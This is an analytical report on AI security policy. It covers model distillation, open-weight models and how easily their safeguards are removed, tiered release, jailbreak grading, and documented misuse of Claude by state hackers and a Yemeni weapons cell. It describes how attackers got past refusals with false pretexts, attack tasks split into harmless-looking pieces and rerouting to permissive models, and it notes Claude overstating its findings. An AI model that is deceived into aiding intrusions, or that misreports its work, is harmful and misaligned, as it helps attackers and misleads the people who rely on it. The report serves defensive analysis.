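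Many people found it hard to sympathise with the accusers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had taken their books from pirate libraries. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over copyrighted training material. It argues that training on public material can be "fair use", which American copyright law allows without permission. Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*, a Romanian article, treats the company's complaint about Moonshot as ironic, but notes a legal difference. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its answers, and the alleged campaign used thousands of accounts to extract reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden.

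That difference matters in a contract dispute, but it doesn't settle the moral question. Authors didn't agree to have their books copied either, and the settlement concerned pirated copies, so the American labs can't claim they always acquired their material properly. The hypocrisy charge is weaker when it is about distillation itself. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when an open model has a permissive licence.

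This affects how much help a lab can expect in stopping others from copying its model, but not whether the lab can stop them. No court has ruled on the accusations, and governments outside the United States may not want to enforce the terms of service of companies that are themselves defending against copyright claims.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The American agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The argument has some force because US export controls have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and distillation lets them use less computing power to discover how to solve a problem. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from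 the Washington think tank CNAS, lists distillation as one of several ways around the shortage, along with smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware.

Anthropic has a stake in this explanation because the company supports the export controls. Critics cite strong Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed, but if those models are strong because of copying, the controls may still be working.

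The public evidence isn't enough to show how much copying has contributed to Chinese AI. EconoTimes points out that counts of exchanges don't measure distillation's contribution, and SCSP, which wants tougher action against distillation, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. In August, eight outside researchers published a paper suggesting that Kimi and one of Z.ai's models may have drawn on the hidden reasoning of American models, as The Stack's *Stolen valor* reported. This is the closest there is to independent evidence, but it concerns whether copying happened rather than how much it helped. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and only the Chinese labs have the data to do this.

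The timing suggests that copying does not fully explain why the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. SCSP reproduces a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. The earliest start the agencies can establish for the campaigns is late 2024, so either most of the narrowing came before them or there was earlier copying that nobody has documented. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about 9 points, even though the alleged copying continued. Copying may still have kept the gap from growing further, since American labs were also improving quickly.

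The claim that China's progress rests on copying weakens the claim that China would overtake any American lab that paused. If Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, a pause in the United States would also deprive them of better models to copy. They could catch up with the last model released, but would find it much harder to overtake it. In a small example of this dependence, Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Chinese labs advance mainly through their own work, a pause would carry a greater risk of losing the lead, but stopping distillation would do little to protect it.

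## Models whose weights anyone can download

Anyone who distills a closed model has to buy its answers and hide from its owner, but they don't have to hide when they use an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, all from Chinese companies. Anthropic accuses all four companies of copying Claude, so some of these models' abilities may come from distillation.

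Because a developer can't recall published weights, any control must come earlier, from the decision to publish, or later, from other people.

### Who uses and alters the models

Besides privacy and the freedom to adapt a model, companies want lower costs and less dependence on a few foreign suppliers, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Some use an open model for simple tasks and pay for a closed one only for harder work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At list prices, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) cites an estimate by the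 investment firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

University researchers and non-profits study open models, and some build their own. Governments are also interested, and Canada's 2026 AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to relying on a few proprietary systems. Armed forces may also use a model against its developer's wishes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

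Volunteers do much of the modification. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of others. Most volunteers adapt a model to a language or a task, but some remove its safeguards. The maker of one free program for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026). The figures are his own, and many of those downloads may be harmless.

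Nobody knows how many criminals use open-weight models, because no company can see what happens on a private machine. Özcan and his co-authors wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet occurred, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. In a test of how readily models help with terrorism, described in 2026 in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. The test did not examine whether terrorists have used such models.

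### Why built-in safeguards are weak

Post-training can teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but it leaves much of the relevant knowledge in the weights. Further training can therefore undo the refusals with few examples, because it only has to get the model to answer.

Developers have had little success so far in making refusals hard to remove. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant methods in minutes. Filters that a developer supplies alongside the weights are even easier to defeat, because the user can leave them off. A company can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when it trains the model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests may miss the change.

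Some of these models have few safeguards to remove. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked on this with UK AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group (University of Oxford, 2025). According to UK AISI, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as safeguards added later, without a significant loss of performance. But filtering billions of web pages is expensive and error-prone. It also works better for removing knowledge of biological weapons than of hacking, because writing good software requires much of what a hacker needs to know.

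### How far behind the open models are

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Weak safeguards on open models would matter less if the lag were years. Epoch measured the lag with its Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind had been no better. The average gap in capability was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

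Epoch used a generous rule for when an open model had caught up with a closed one. Because the scores are estimates, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025).

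The true lag may be longer than Epoch's estimate of four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Epoch also can't score models that closed labs haven't released. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers may run open models through hosting companies that make them perform worse.

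UK AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave models 70 separate tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows its results alongside Epoch's.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, generous rule | Best available each day | 4 months |
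| Epoch's index, strict rule | Best available each day | 6 months |
| Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

UK AISI reports that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. The simulated network also had no defenders. On the other hand, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

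In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes the longer lag on the network attack as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. He is a co-founder of Anthropic and has an interest in that conclusion, though it is consistent with Epoch's point about private tests. UK AISI is more cautious because it used few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

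The lag may also have changed since. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open models could make similar gains. In July, UK AISI examined it with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well behind the best American models. On average it reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, models tried to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 ran its own code on the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*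 suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts would give an attacker a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and a real company might notice the early failures. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

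### What a five-month delay could buy

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. For example, suppose a closed lab finishes a model on 1 January that is far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws. The lab withholds it from the public, and an open-weight model with the same skill appears on 1 June. If nobody steals the first model and no rival sells a similar one, attackers go without the skill for five months.

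The delay achieves little if the lab keeps the model entirely to itself. But suppose it gives software makers access, and they spend January finding and repairing flaws. Their customers then have four months to install the updates. If customers update half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 6 per cent are still exposed on 1 June. If they take four months to update half, 50 per cent are still exposed. With a lag of seven months, the two figures would fall to about 2 and 35 per cent.

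The delay therefore helps some organizations much more than others. A large bank with its own security team can use most of the five months. A small hospital with old equipment that nobody updates gains almost nothing, and five months is too short to replace the machinery in a power station. The delay also hurts honest customers who would have used the model for other work.

Withholding the model after 1 June would do little more to stop attackers, because they could then download a similar one. Withholding it might lengthen the lag, since rivals couldn't buy its answers to train their own models on. But an advance in the next closed model starts another five-month period, and if advances come every few months, slow organisations will still be dealing with one when the next arrives.

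### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and his co-authors propose a tiered system as an alternative to publishing everything or nothing. More dangerous capabilities would require better evidence of safety, and developers would publish weights only when they could credibly show how to reduce the risks. Waiting for proof of harm would be too late, because a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are published. Özcan and his co-authors also want common standards, since one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

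DeepSeek adopted a system of this kind on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes its three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

- **L1.** The model is weaker in that area than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after the usual safety tests.
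- **L2.** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval.
- **L3.** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its limits.

DeepSeek's internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. The company also tests models without the filters that protect its online service. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval for the online service does not authorise publication of the weights, and DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold any particular model.

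The policy gives DeepSeek a procedure for deciding against a release, but the threshold depends on what other companies have released. If another company publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The reasoning is that a new model adds little risk if people can already download something equally dangerous. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b shows the appeal of this reasoning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, but that other open models did about as well. But each release can look harmless by this standard while the overall danger grows.

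Tiered release also depends on tests that may not be able to establish whether a model is safe to release. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Requiring proof of safety could therefore block nearly every advanced model, while requiring only that tests find nothing alarming could let a dangerous model through.

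### The argument that restriction moves the risk elsewhere

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt a smaller version to run on ordinary servers. Gomes expects that without this option, people would turn to foreign services, smuggled chips or unapproved tools, and regulators would see less of what they do.

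His evidence shows that people do evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and 69 per cent of organisations in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But these cases concern chips and office rules rather than published weights. They also don't show how much more people would have used the forbidden chips and tools without the restrictions, which may have reduced total use even though some people evaded them.

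Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to retraining. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of one of its closed models with as few as ten examples. This weakens any claim that closed models are safe, but a closed lab, unlike an open-weight developer, can inspect its customers' training examples and shut down the altered model.

Openness has benefits that don't depend on his theory. Outside researchers can test a model without the developer's permission, and a company that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer raises prices or withdraws it. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that government restriction is a greater danger than open models because it could harm innovation and let the state interfere with access to information. Chatham House warns that a British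 ban on Chinese open models would most hurt firms that can't afford the leading American labs' models.

Open weights don't remove every form of dependence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. Still, a user who has the weights can modify the model or switch to another, which is much harder for a customer whose software depends on one company's service.

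The case for openness is convincing for the great majority of models, because their misuse would cause limited harm. It is weaker for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because the harm done by a single malicious user could outweigh the benefits to many others. The hard cases are models like Kimi K3, which can break into poorly defended networks but fall well short of the best closed models.

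### What people can still control

Developers have the most control before they release the weights. UK AISI recommends letting auditors examine the weights and retrain the model to do harm, since an attacker could do the same. A developer can also offer a model through its own service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This gives the developer time to find problems, though a few months of observation won't reveal everything people might do with an altered copy.

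Hosting sites decide for themselves what to delete. GitHub, where developers share code, told the Financial Times that it prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used for them if the code has educational value. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many users have to rent access from companies that can watch for abuse much as a closed lab does. Those companies can't watch people who run smaller models at home.

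Gomes wants to build some of this oversight into the chips, which could record large training runs or limit unapproved ones. Such chips might detect someone building a new model or running many copies of an existing one. They would be much less useful for stopping someone from removing a model's safeguards, which takes minutes and very little computing. Existing chips without these features would also remain in use for years. Khawam likewise thinks export controls can work only at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

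Governments can forbid releases within their own borders. American restrictions on American developers would not have prevented any of the four Chinese releases, and they might be challenged in court. The US constitution protects speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. China could stop its own companies, but it did not block DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers that officials didn't see these models as an unacceptable risk. Open models help China spread its technology abroad while it is short of computing power, but Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, caution that state support may not last.

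### Preparing for models that are already out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than on drastic measures to contain AI. Their essay in AI Snake Oil compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and left people in charge. They expect institutions to have time to adapt, because organisations adopt new methods slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think regulators can act as new uses appear. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, without restricting who could own a trading program.

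For open-weight models, resilience means faster software updates, backups that survive an attack, and better protection against fraud. These measures work against any attacker, whether the attacker's model is open, stolen or closed. They are also the only measures that help once a model's weights are in circulation.

The argument is weakest on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption comes largely from fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where regulation and the fear of mistakes slow organisations down. Criminals face no such rules and can try a new model the day it appears, while a hospital they attack may need months to approve an update. Resilience is therefore a better answer to fraud and ordinary hacking, where defenders can recover and learn, than to an engineered disease, where the first successful attack could be a disaster. For dangers of that kind, even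 a restriction that some people evade may be justified if it gives defenders a few more months.

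## Malicious users of a lab's own service

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a lab with a closed service can watch for malicious customers and cut off their access. Anthropic has described two such cases, one in which a state-sponsored group used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and another in which militants in Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic banned the users in both cases, but only after Claude had done a good deal of work for them.

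### Spies posing as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

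The hackers first had to get round Claude's training to refuse such work. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. They had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Checking whether a password works is routine for a security professional, and a copy that saw only that task had little reason to refuse it.

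Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At the busiest times, the group's software sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could type.

That estimate covers the attacks but not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Klein thinks the campaign would have needed a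 team of about ten people without Claude. This may be a better measure of Claude's contribution than the percentage, though both are Anthropic's own estimates.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The report contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations recognise the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all already widely available and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated. Klein replied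 that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't show which tasks AI accelerated.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American service when they could run a model of their own. She suggested they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool available and the hackers expected to finish some of their work before anyone noticed, in which case the monitoring did not deter them.

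Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. But the group had apparently already given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Closing an account stops intruders from using the model, but it does not remove them from networks they have already entered.

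### Rocket software in Yemen

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also counted the copying of its models, describes a cell in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic did not name the group, but Arab News' *Yemen's Houthis used Claude AI to build guided weapons* says the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, were probably involved.

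The cell already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through because the cell concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests got through.

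The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had a working weapon. It banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners, and it recently introduced classifiers designed to catch more weapons work. By the time of the ban, however, the cell had used Claude's help to build simulation tools that ran offline, so the ban couldn't stop the cell from using them.

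### What each layer of defence misses

Labs combine several defences because none is reliable alone. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can base its refusals only on the conversation, so a user may get past it by lying. Some jailbreaks disguise a request as role-play, while others approach a forbidden subject gradually over several exchanges, as Kumari explains in *Explained*. Developers can train a model to resist known tricks, but users keep looking for new ones.

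Classifiers give a lab a second chance to stop misuse, since a trick that works on the model may not work on a separate program. The main difficulty is that much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing a known flaw. Penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems, falls in between. Fable's classifiers are meant to block it because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission. They also block many harmless requests that look similar. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable than for earlier models, which should stop more attackers but will also hinder more defenders.

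Sometimes no single request looks suspicious. In another case from Anthropic's September report, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods through third countries, probably for government and defence customers. The buyer's price enquiries and supplier searches would have looked like those of any purchasing department to a classifier that examined them one at a time.

Account checks can keep out people whom a lab has banned or doesn't serve, but resellers and thieves can get round them. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared in the provider's records as a paying customer's.

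Staff can also search stored conversations for patterns that emerge only over weeks. But some business customers use *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers, so staff can't search them later. One reseller used it to hide the requests of dozens of life scientists, some of whom had ties to military institutions.

Anthropic banned this reseller's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also warned the other labs affected. Sharing information this way can stop a banned user from moving to another lab, but a lab can share only what it has found, and each recipient decides how to respond.

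Layers of safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of malicious requests, and their failures are independent, only 0.1 per cent get through all three. But someone who splits a weapons project into ordinary programming tasks can get past both refusal training and classifiers, because each task looks harmless to both. If those two layers always fail together, 1 per cent get through, ten times as many.

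### A common scale for jailbreaks

Researchers who find a jailbreak often disagree with the developer about how serious it is. Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that labs listen to such reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the first version of a shared framework for rating jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework resembles the system that security engineers use to rate software flaws.

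In July Anthropic had published a draft scale of its own for cyber jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The total of the four scores sets a minimum grade, which reviewers may raise but not lower. This makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding, though someone still has to assign the scores.

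A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets a 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, but today it would get a 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But the grade, like DeepSeek's release tiers, depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's grade can fall even though it remains just as useful to a criminal.

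### Why a good filter flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in 100,000 is malicious. A filter detects 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Malicious users | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,000 | about 1.2 billion |
| Flagged | 11,880 | about 1.2 million |
| Missed | 120 | – |

The chance that a flagged user is malicious is 11,880 divided by the total number of flagged users:

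11,880 / (11,880 + 1,199,988) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1 per cent of the flagged users are malicious, even though the filter is very accurate, because innocent users greatly outnumber malicious ones. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. If the lab banned everyone the filter flagged, it would ban about a hundred innocent people for each malicious user. If staff instead spent ten minutes reviewing each case, the work would take about 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers.

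The problem gets worse if the false-alarm rate applies to each request rather than each user. An innocent person who sends 50 requests a week, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has about a 5 per cent chance of triggering at least one. With 1.2 billion such users, the filter would flag nearly 60 million of them a week.

A lab could require stronger evidence before the filter flags a user. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent, and the filter would then probably miss more offenders. Adding a second check helps more. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 11,760 offenders and 1,200 innocent people would be flagged by both, so 91 per cent of that group would be malicious. Real checks are rarely independent, however, because a virologist or a penetration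 tester is likely to trigger both. It therefore makes sense to refuse only a single answer after a first alarm and to save bans for cases that staff have investigated.

The 120 offenders the filter misses may also be among the most dangerous. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look beneficial. A filter that catches 99 per cent of all offenders could do much worse against trained spies or weapons scientists.

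### How much the AI adds

The harm a lab can prevent by blocking a user depends on how much its model would have helped. For hacking, the help appears substantial. Besides Klein's comparison with a team of ten, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until they couldn't. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because replacing the tools took work. This method takes away much of that time. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from showing that its model is capable and its investigators vigilant, but it is specific enough to take seriously.

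Biology is harder to judge, because a person with good instructions still has to carry out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. Some worked with AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

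The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the work, but only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it succeeded. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial cannot rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate.

The participants also used models from mid-2025. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

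A trial with novices doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited, mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. A stronger model might help an expert much more.

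The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had made it easy for amateurs to build a virus. It is much weaker evidence about trained scientists or later models.

### Do offenders simply move elsewhere?

Supporters of closed models can point out that Anthropic saw the Yemeni weapons work while it was under way and learned that a test had failed. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, to find patterns that could help it recognise other attackers.

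Sceptics answer that a banned user will find another model. The reseller for life scientists changed its service so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. It also had a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes, because the developer presented them as a way to deal with excessive refusals. A Chinese developer of radar-jamming software used Claude alongside a model that ran on the developer's own network, where no outside company could shut it off.

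Closed services also differ greatly in how well they resist misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of finding a widely effective jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading closed models. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for the two strongest models and hundreds for the two weakest. It argues that the safety of the whole field depends on the weakest models, much as the labs' protection against distillation does. Someone refused by every service can still download a model.

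Whether moving elsewhere defeats the lab's safeguards depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose a proportion *m* of the people a lab turns away switch to another model, which gives them a fraction *r* of the help they would have had. The lab then prevents this share of the help:

1 − *m* × *r*

If a lab blocks malicious users and they all switch to a model that is 80 per cent as useful to them, the lab prevents 20 per cent of the harm they would have done with its own model. If half of them give up and the rest switch, it prevents 60 per cent. If they all switch to an equally good model, it prevents none.

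Many models can write a good enough scam email, so *r* is close to 1 and refusing does little more than inconvenience the scammer. Only a few models may be useful for the most advanced hacking or biology, and an offender who has to use a weaker one can do much less. The sceptics are therefore largely right about ordinary fraud, but their argument is much weaker for the newest capabilities, at least until other developers catch up. Even when an offender switches to another model, the lab may have learned enough to warn victims and other companies.

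Nobody knows what share of abuse the labs catch. Anthropic's cases show that a lab can detect serious misuse, sometimes after weeks of activity. But they include only misuse the company found, and it chose them because they were notable rather than typical.

Anthropic has concluded that monitoring all users isn't enough in biology. It argues that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical work, so the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A lab that does this no longer has to find a few offenders among a billion people, but it has to decide whom to trust and keep everyone else out.

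## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the outsiders who got in

Anthropic had already tried limiting a dangerous cybersecurity capability to trusted users. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. A source told Bloomberg that a small online group was using the model without permission that same day.

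### Why Anthropic withheld the model

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, steal data or take control. An *exploit* is the code or input that takes advantage of the mistake. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

In a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to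 turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, video and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so Anthropic wanted safeguards that could tell the two apart. It didn't have them in April, so it restricted who could use the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added that, to the company's knowledge, no other developer had such safeguards either.

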